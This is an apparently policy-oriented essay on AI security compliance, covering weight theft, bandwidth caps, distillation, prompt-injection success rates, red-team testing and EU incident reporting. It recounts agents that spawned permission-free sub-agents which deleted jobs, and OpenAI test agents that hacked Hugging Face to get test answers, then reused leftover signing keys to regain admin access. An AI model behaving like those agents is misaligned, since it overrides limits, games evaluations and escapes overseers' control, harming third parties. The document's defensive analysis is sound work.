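Insiders were among the threats that worried the specialists most. Background checks, logging and a way for colleagues to report concerns all help, and they also protect against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. AI agents now need similar treatment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, describes an agent at the company that was working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks it was a mistake but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring those agents. An access review should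 cover which agents can reach the weights and what permissions they can pass on to other agents.

### Encryption during use and checks against swapped files

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them into memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them there. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The processor keeps the contents of memory encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. To get the key that decrypts the weights, the machine has to send a key server a signed description of the software it is running. The server releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. This makes the weights hard to read even for the company that owns the data centre.

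The protection fails if the approved software itself has a flaw that leaks them, and it depends on the chip maker. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly favoured the technique but considered it unready for production in mid-2024. It remains unfinished business. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists what the field should work on, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. (Some of the authors work for security firms that could profit from the paper's recommendations.)

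An attacker may replace a model's weights with ones that contain a backdoor instead of stealing the originals. Signatures can detect this swap, as they can for training data, but in both cases they miss tampering that happened before the signing. Every machine has to verify the signature each time it loads the model, because a check at installation can't detect a later swap.

### Limits on outgoing data

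Because frontier weights are so large, a developer can make them slow to steal by capping how fast data can leave the network. Suppose the file is one terabyte, which is 8 × 10^12 bits:

at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

at 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10^12 / 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

The cap doesn't stop the theft. It gives the security team nine days to notice it instead of an afternoon. The example makes several assumptions, and the thief will try to break each of them:

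- The thief uses one link. With ten capped links at once, the copy takes about 22 hours.
- The file can't shrink. If each weight takes up 16 bits and the thief rounds it to 4, the job takes 2.3 days, and the stolen model works somewhat less well.
- There is no other way out. The cap does nothing about a drive in someone's bag or a second copy on an uncapped network.
- Somebody is watching. If nobody reads the alert for ten days, the cap has achieved nothing.

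RAND's specialists argued heatedly about whether such caps are worth having, and rough arithmetic suggests why. At about four bytes per word fragment, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry around 300,000 fragments a second, which is plenty for a modest service. A provider with 100 times as many customers needs 100 times the bandwidth, and at that speed an attacker can again copy out the terabyte in 2.2 hours. The cap is therefore most useful on networks used for storing weights or for research, and least useful on those that serve the public.

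A thief who controls one of those public-facing servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for this. The check is meant to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a developer move from RAND's level 3 to level 4.

Bandwidth caps don't protect small models. A tumour detector with 100 million weights at two bytes each is a 200-megabyte file, which can be copied out under a 10-megabit-per-second cap in less than three minutes. Its vendor has to rely on access controls and encryption.

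An assessor can test a cap by having someone try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, without warning the security team, and timing how long it takes before anyone stops the transfer. If the whole file gets out first, the developer needs a lower cap or staff who respond faster.

### The EU's code and what developers promise

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including cybersecurity for those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI and Google. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the code's chapter on safety and security. Each signatory writes a framework for managing these risks, including its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and reviews it at least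 once a year. If a model doesn't meet the criteria, the signatory has to hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add protections and assess the risks again.

Here again, the company writes its own plan, so it may promise too little. But signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, so they have less excuse for leaving out details.

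The most informative part of a weight security plan is a list of the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic gives one in its February 2026 risk report. Its protections are meant to stop most attackers without state backing, such as criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They aren't designed to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines the last group as insiders who have persistent access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, so the protections aren't designed to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal falls short of that level even if all its controls work perfectly.

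Anthropic lists ten such controls, including caps on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access, a ban on unapproved software, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The August report also lists ten, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six without identifying which. An outsider can't tell which controls have known weaknesses, though a regulator with the unredacted text could.

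In the July 2026 version of its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections. It also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can, for example, replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but its previous policy promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. Even that policy was hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% for pairing each risk threshold with a measurable standard of containment.

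Anthropic says which attackers it is defending against. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other developers have made no public security commitments.

The companies' reported security is no better than what they have promised. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic disputes the findings because RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's account. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an outside reviewer can miss good defences as well as bad ones. But the result fits Anthropic's description of its goals, and the company wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included,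 can reliably stop the best state hackers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model and mentions reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of RAND's national security specialists said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

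### Models on devices that attackers hold

A cap on outgoing data does not protect a model inside a car that the attacker has bought. To run the model without a network connection, the car has to hold both the weights and the key that decrypts them. The manufacturer can put the key in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes extraction slower and more expensive. But the attacker can work on the car for months and buy another if it breaks. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because every car of that type carries the same weights. RAND's list of attack routes includes breaking into protected hardware and side-channel attacks, in which the attacker deduces secrets from signals such as a chip's power use.

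Better hardware may come, such as a tamper-proof module for weights, which the specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked eighth in importance. Until then, a carmaker can limit what thieves could take, for instance by putting a small, specialised model in the car and keeping the large model it was distilled from on a server. An army can load a drone's decryption key just before each flight, into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. An enemy who shoots the drone down would then usually get only an encrypted file, though one who captures it with the power on might get more.

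A programme should assume that attackers will eventually obtain any model on a device outside the organisation's control. Assessors should therefore check mainly whether the manufacturer has tested the system against attackers who know the weights, rather than how well it has hidden them. The manufacturer should also keep data that must stay secret, such as classified sensor data, out of the model's training set.

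### Imitation through bulk queries

Guarding a model's weights does not stop others from imitating the model. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of this in early 2026, one of several such accusations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of word fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through millions of interactions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

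The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the September advisory lists which model each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests.

A limit on queries per account, which RAND includes at level 3, doesn't achieve much alone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers an imitation attack successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts and the resulting copy gets better at high-risk tasks such as hacking. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged under 700 exchanges per account. At that rate, an attacker would need only about 15 accounts, if each exchange counts as a transcript. A developer therefore has to look for groups of accounts that share payment details, are active at similar times or ask similar questions, and check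 customers' identities before allowing them heavy use.

Another defence is to make the answers less useful for training other models. Agents write short notes between actions, and these notes show much of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite them as shorter paraphrases before the customer sees them. To test this, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. They improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust". A compliance programme could require this kind of test from any developer that sells access to a frontier model, since it measures how much other models improve by training on the transcripts, which is what the developer wants to prevent.

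Governments can add penalties, but the companies named are mostly beyond the reach of American courts. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories much. Closing off imitation and other ways of getting at a model's abilities also makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, according to Anthropic's August report. A developer that restricts access to its API should therefore expect more attempts to steal weights from its data centre.

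### Models whose weights are published

Once a developer has published a model's weights, securing individual copies has no value, according to RAND. Chinese developers especially have embraced publication, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), so a programme that only kept weights secret would do little for many widely used models.

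A compliance programme can regulate what a developer does before it publishes a model's weights. The developer needs to protect the weights until it has decided to release them, and because it can't take them back, that decision deserves a documented review like the suitability test. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it to remove its restrictions, so the developer should test what the model can do without them. A developer that plans to publish can also prepare, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Filters around a company's API don't apply to a stolen copy of the model, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could be like published ones without any of the mitigations.

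The AI Act exempts providers of models under free and open licences from certain duties, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that the exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk.

After a model is published, the main security problem is whether users have the genuine file. Developers should sign what they publish, hosting sites should keep the signatures intact, and organisations should verify a model they download before using it. A hospital that adapts a published model to its own scans creates new weights, which may reveal something about its patients and need the usual protection. The hospital also has to assume that an attacker can practise attacks on the published model.

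When a published model can do everything that a developer's older secret model can, guarding the older one against theft at level 3 or 4 mostly wastes money, so a programme should let the developer apply for a lower level. RAND lists whether comparable abilities are available elsewhere as one consideration in choosing a security level. The integrity checks should stay, because customers who rely on the older model would suffer just as much if someone replaced it.

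## Setting requirements for attacks that cannot be fully prevented

Even if a developer fully protects its training data and weights, its assistant can still obey an instruction hidden in an email. The attack comes through the same inputs the assistant needs for ordinary work, so the developer can't block them without making the product useless.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that changing a single pixel can make a classifier misclassify an image with high confidence. But many of the studies used toy datasets, and low-resolution images are especially vulnerable, so the danger to hospital scans is probably smaller than these results suggest.

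Prompt injection is the main worry with language models. It still tops the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

### What NIST's proof shows

The theoretical limit that NIST announced in June concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats all of a system's guardrails as one checking program with fixed rules. The proof then borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of rules can't prove every mathematical truth. It uses a later version of his result, about how far a text can be compressed:

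1. Pick a large number n, such as a million. There are infinitely many prompts that the guardrails ought to block, but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. So no program that short can print some of these prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could prove this about one particular prompt.
3. Somebody could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
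4. Apart from the number n, that program has a fixed length, and writing down a million takes only about 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no such program can print.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement about any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, whatever kind of model they protect. A second version of the argument covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and assumes that they have far fewer guardrails than there are possible harmful prompts.

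The proof gives attackers no way to find such a prompt and defenders no estimate of how often attacks will succeed. Its last step is also less rigorous than the rest, because the statement the checker can't prove is about compression, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how far it can be compressed. For example, a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. Rule writers should therefore rely more on measured success rates than on the proof.

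### The UK's position

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no boundary between instructions and data. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but they may never be able to fix it completely in a language model.

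The Centre advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool, so the suitability test should cover risk tolerance.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and, according to NIST, with British and American government institutes. In the contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

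Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a larger contest in November 2026, in which people sent 5.7 million messages to newer models. They broke through 2.8% of the time, and the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model at all, so the average understates what a skilled attacker can do.

The best models have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. But if the true failure rate were 2.3%, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. In another challenge, some 6,000 attempts failed, but Willison (2026) notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

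Results also depend on what the model is doing and on the safeguards around it. According to VentureBeat, the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards cut the success rate against a browser agent using Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A vendor therefore can't rely on the model developer's best figure if its own product has different tools or weaker safeguards.

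### Why a pass mark for one try misleads

Suppose a rule allows attacks to succeed on at most 1% of single tries, and a system just meets it. If an attacker can try 100 times, and each try is independent of the others, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the risk of a successful attack over 100 attempts down to 1%, the rule would have to limit the success rate of a single attempt to about 0.01%. A tester would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that a system met that limit. Automated attackers can make that many attempts, but a small team of human testers can't.

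Real attack attempts are rarely independent of each other. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| System | One try | Repeated tries, measured | Repeated tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% after 10 |
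| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% after 200 |

An attacker with 100 tries would be about as likely to succeed against Opus 4.5 as against the hypothetical system with independent tries, although the success rate for a single try was almost five times as high against Opus 4.5. A requirement that a single try succeed no more than 1% of the time would therefore reject Opus 4.5 and accept the hypothetical system, despite their similar resistance to a persistent attacker.

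One likely reason for the difference is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest. The success rate for a single try is then 1%, and more tries at the same task don't raise it. But an attacker who can choose the task will find the weak one and then succeed every time. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, in which case the formula may underestimate the risk.

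A rule should require the success rate after a stated number of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100, by an attacker who adapts to the system's responses. It should also require the share of tasks on which at least one try succeeded. Developers don't yet measure the same things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported in April how well GPT-5.5 resisted attacks the company already knew about. Buyers can't compare that score with Anthropic's figures.

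### Testing before release and after changes

A programme can require organisations to attack their own systems before release, and again whenever they change the model, its instructions or its tools. An assessor can compare the test dates with the record of changes, and read the logs of the attempted attacks as well as the summary.

Old public tests won't be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already saturated the common ones, and that its existing methods of testing couldn't keep up. It trained a model to look for new attacks instead, so that it could fix weaknesses before wider release. An assessor who receives a good result from such a test should check several things:

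- **The product.** The testers should have attacked the version customers get, with the same tools and safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.
- **The attacker.** Gray Swan tested the model Beam with an automated attacker trained against Claude models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore urges caution in comparing scores across models. An attacker trained on one model may miss weaknesses in another.
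- **The variety of attacks.** Thousands of successful attacks may be the same one repeated, as Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out. The assessor should ask how many were different in kind.
- **The scoring.** In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models voted on whether each apparent success was real. An assessor can judge a sample of such cases by hand.

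### Limiting what a successful attack can do

David C recommends ordinary software controls that restrict what a system can do even when an attacker has fooled the model. One principle is that a model reading material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads a stranger's CV could return a score, but it couldn't open other candidates' files or send email.

An assessor can check this rule without fooling the model, by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying the forbidden action directly. If the server refuses, the wording of an attacker's prompt makes no difference. The drawback is that the rule limits what many people want an assistant for, which is to act on emails from strangers.

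Human approval lets an agent take some risky actions without leaving the decision to the model. Willison advises against using language models where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, so a programme could require approval for large payments, deletions and anything else that is hard to undo. The approver should see the actual amount and account number, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control its summary. An assessor can check that the payment system rejects orders without approval. Someone who approves 600 requests an hour isn't reading them, so the assessor can also submit some bad requests unannounced and count how many the approvers stop.

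A self-driving car approaching a stop sign does not have time to wait for approval. The carmaker could instead program the car to compare what its camera detects with a map of known signs, and to slow down if the two do not match.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, cutting 100 attempts to 10 reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to just under 10%. This works only if the attacker has to go through the organisation's own system and can't avoid the limit by using many accounts, which is hard to prevent without monitoring. Rate limiting does little against hidden instructions that the attacker has perfected elsewhere and posted on a page that thousands of agents will read.

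For agents, limiting actions is often more useful than limiting queries. If an agent can send only 20 emails an hour, a successful attacker can't use it to send 20,000 in a morning. An assessor can test both limits by trying to exceed them from several accounts at once.

### Keeping defences up to date

NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. That seems a sensible goal against ordinary criminals, but a hostile state may be willing to spend far more than most companies.

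Vassilev suggests adding newly discovered prompts to the guardrails, while David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Blocking one sentence does achieve little, as David C warns, but Vassilev's approach is useful when the update also stops new versions of the attack, because attackers then find it harder to discover the next one. An assessor can pick an attack from the organisation's records, check how long the fix took, and try variations that the developer hasn't seen.

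Updates can also make a system less secure. Zorz reports on research in which training agents on more prompt injections made them easier to hijack. A programme should therefore require organisations to repeat their earlier tests, including tests of ordinary work, after every update, and allow them to reverse an update that fails.

### Reasonable effort and who judges it

If a rule simply required systems to resist prompt injection, no honest developer could declare that its system complied, because these attacks cannot be fully prevented. Less honest developers would declare it anyway, which would put honest companies at a disadvantage. Assessors would probably learn to accept long descriptions of defences in place of evidence that they worked.

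The law often requires reasonable effort instead of perfect results. In a negligence case, for example, a driver who took reasonable care may not be liable for an accident. Comiter took the same approach in the Belfer Center report. But a requirement to make reasonable efforts can mean as little as a requirement to "resist" attacks if each company decides for itself what is reasonable.

A programme can avoid much of this problem by separating what organisations control from what they don't. Rules can be strict about what organisations fully control, such as whether an agent has access to the payroll, whether a large payment needs approval, and whether anyone tested the latest version. Reasonable effort is a better standard for how well the model itself resists attack, because nobody can guarantee the result.

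Somebody still has to decide how much resistance to attack is reasonable. The company knows its system best but has an interest in a low standard. An assessor paid by the company shares some of that interest, and different assessors may disagree. A court usually decides only after an attack, when the weakness looks obvious. The draft standard prEN 18282 will probably let providers set many of the pass marks themselves.

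A sector regulator is better placed than legislators to set the limit on attack success rates, provided it can change the figure quickly. In one Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 in May to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, The Decoder reports. Opus 4.8 would have failed a 5% limit that Opus 5 would have met easily two months later. Legislators should therefore specify who sets the limit and how often it is reviewed, but leave the number out of the law.

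The regulator will need independent measurements. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data, which makes its scores harder to inflate. But it also tests models for their developers, so the regulator should find out who paid for each result.

The limit could also depend on what the system is allowed to do. A cheap model that fails against one attack in ten may be good enough to summarise public web pages for a human reader, but it shouldn't be able to move money. A small company could then use such a model without pretending that it resists attacks as well as the best model on the market.

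## Detecting attacks, limiting damage and reporting

Some attacks will succeed whatever limit a regulator sets, so a programme also needs rules for detecting, containing and reporting them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of such rules because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, have published detailed accounts.

### How two companies noticed the same break-in

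While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on those models attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it held the answers to the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, and others on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) says in its public statement that they also entered four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the public models and datasets that other developers download.

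Hugging Face noticed first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise, and several signals together pointed to an intrusion. OpenAI had warnings much earlier, as its technical report shows:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
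- **5 July.** Another alert followed after agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 to 21 July.** A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st.

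OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who received it didn't treat it as serious. OpenAI would have largely complied with a rule that only required monitoring. A better rule would require someone to record what they decided about each serious alert and why, and a second person to review any decision to carry on.

### Why queries cause more false alarms than break-ins

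In the Belfer Center report, Comiter argues that ordinary intrusion detection is enough when an organisation keeps its datasets and models in one central store. Few people and programs have a reason to read a file of weights, so staff can investigate every unexpected read. A cap on outgoing data gives them more time to investigate. An army gets no alert when an enemy copies the model from a captured drone, so it should treat losing the drone as theft of the model.

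Attackers who use an API don't break into the system. In Comiter's example, a user who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be an attacker or a developer testing an app.

False alarms are a problem even with a good detector, because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a filter has 100,000 customer accounts and 20 of them are preparing an attack. The detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.)

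real alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alerts: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 57 is real. If the company makes the detector stricter, so that it flags 0.1% of honest customers but catches only 60% of attackers, it gets 12 real alerts and 100 false ones. Almost nine in ten alerts are still false, and the detector misses eight attackers.

A company that blocked every flagged account would lose many customers, and staff who had to read a thousand alerts would soon stop reading them carefully. The first response should therefore cause little disruption to customers and little work for staff. The company could slow the account down, or stop returning confidence scores, which help an attacker see whether each change is working. It could also let developers register their tests in advance, so that the same pattern from an unregistered account would be more suspicious. Attackers could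 register too, but they would have to give a name to do so.

An assessor can hire someone to prepare an attack through the API and see whether the company reacts in time. Vassilev and colleagues found that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so an alarm that goes off after 1,000 would usually be too late. The tester should also spread the queries over many accounts, as a real attacker would.

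### Who decides, and when to switch the system off

Comiter wants organisations to write response plans for the attacks they consider most likely, and to follow them as soon as they discover an intrusion or an attack being prepared. Each plan should name the person who can switch the system off, including at weekends. The agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

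That person will rarely be certain that an attack is under way. Suppose a hospital can send its scans to human radiologists instead of the tumour detector, at a cost of $30,000 a day in overtime, and that a compromised detector would do $1 million of damage a day. (Both figures are invented.) If p is the probability that the detector is compromised, the hospital should switch it off when:

p × 1,000,000 > 30,000, or p > 3%

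At that threshold, most shutdowns will prove unnecessary, so the hospital mustn't punish staff for them. Stopping an internal test costs even less than radiologists' overtime, which suggests that OpenAI's staff should have stopped theirs in June on fairly weak evidence. One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it deserves more caution and should require two people to agree that it is safe.

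Some plans also depend on outsiders, such as the police. Comiter wants police to send officers to an altered stop sign as they would to a broken traffic light, but faster, because human drivers can cope with a broken light, whereas a driverless car may drive past a sign it can't recognise. Officers need to know that what looks like graffiti may be an attack, and the police need a contact at the car's manufacturer.

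Restoring a clean system takes several steps:

1. Save the logs and a copy of the compromised model, so that investigators can work out what happened.
2. Cancel every credential the attacker could have seen, including those with no sign of misuse.
3. Load a signed copy of the model from before the attack. If someone had already poisoned the training data by then, remove the poisoned data and retrain.
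4. Test the restored model on ordinary work and against the attack that succeeded.
5. Restart with limited permissions and watch it closely.

OpenAI had trouble with the second step. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The company also had trouble finding every copy of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but they found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

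Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. It advises choosing and checking such a model before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords in the log from reaching another company.

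### A map of one dataset, three models and seven products

Comiter wants the response team to be able to read the affected systems straight off the shared-vulnerability map, without further analysis.

Suppose a company used one dataset of street photographs to train model B, which detects pedestrians, in January and model A, which reads road signs, in April. In May it fine-tuned A on more photographs from the same dataset to make model C, which reads temporary roadworks signs. The company sells seven products built on these models.

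| Product | Model | If someone poisoned the dataset in March | If someone stole model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | A and B | Check A | Test first |
| Speed warnings for lorries | A | Check A | Test first |
| Map updates | A | Check A | Test, but less urgently |
| Emergency braking for vans | B | No check needed | Check how B was stored |
| Pedestrian counts | B | No check needed | Check how B was stored |
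| Roadworks alerts | C | Check A and C | Test next |
| Roadworks inspections | C | Check A and C | Test next |

If the dataset is poisoned, the company needs to know whether the models were trained on the bad data. B was trained before the poisoning, so its two products can stay in service, provided nobody has retrained it since. Without these dates, the company would have to check all seven products. C needs particular care, because it could have picked up a backdoor from A even if its fine-tuning photographs were clean. The company should start with the taxi and the lorries, where a failure could kill someone.

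The theft of A doesn't change how any of the models behave, so the company doesn't need to remove poison or retrain immediately. It needs to find out how easily someone who has A's weights could fool the products. Attacks on A will work on the three products that use it and may well work on C, which began as a copy of A. They are less likely to work on B, which does a different job. But if B was on the same server, the thief may have it too. And if the thief could write to that server, the company should verify the signatures on all three models.

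The map therefore has to record training dates, which models came from other models, where every copy is, and which products use what. An assessor can test it by naming a dataset without warning and timing how long the company takes to list the affected products.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. A shared-vulnerability map shows which products contain a given component, so a company that has bills of materials for all its products can produce much of the map by searching them.

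Bills of materials have a big advantage over Comiter's map because they can pass from one company to another. A hospital with one for its tumour detector can check whether the detector contains a model that someone else has reported as compromised. But the list is only as complete as the supplier makes it, and the supplier may not know what data the original developer used. The list also won't normally show which machines hold copies of the company's weights or who can log in to those machines.

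A list of an AI system's components should also include ordinary software. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, describes how an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the software library TanStack in May. The attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some credentials. A list of only models and datasets would not have included the compromised packages.

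### Who has to report, to whom and how quickly

One attack can trigger several reporting duties with different deadlines. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that victims' usual duties under EU law still apply when the attacker is an AI agent. The main ones are in the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIS2 (its cybersecurity law for important organisations such as energy suppliers). The AI Act adds duties for the company that made the AI.

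| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Who else learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or less in the worst cases | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Others only if the authorities or the company tell them |
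| GDPR | A breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority | The people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month for the final report | National cybersecurity authority | Customers, where appropriate |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident occurs when a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An indirect link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. If a tumour detector gives a wrong analysis and a doctor who relies on it then harms the patient, the vendor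 has to report the incident.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to reload a clean model quickly should therefore save the compromised one first. These duties have not yet been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027.

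General-purpose models with systemic risk come under Article 55, which already applies but sets no reporting deadline in days. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. The Commission has published a form for these reports, and filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies somewhat less reluctant to file.

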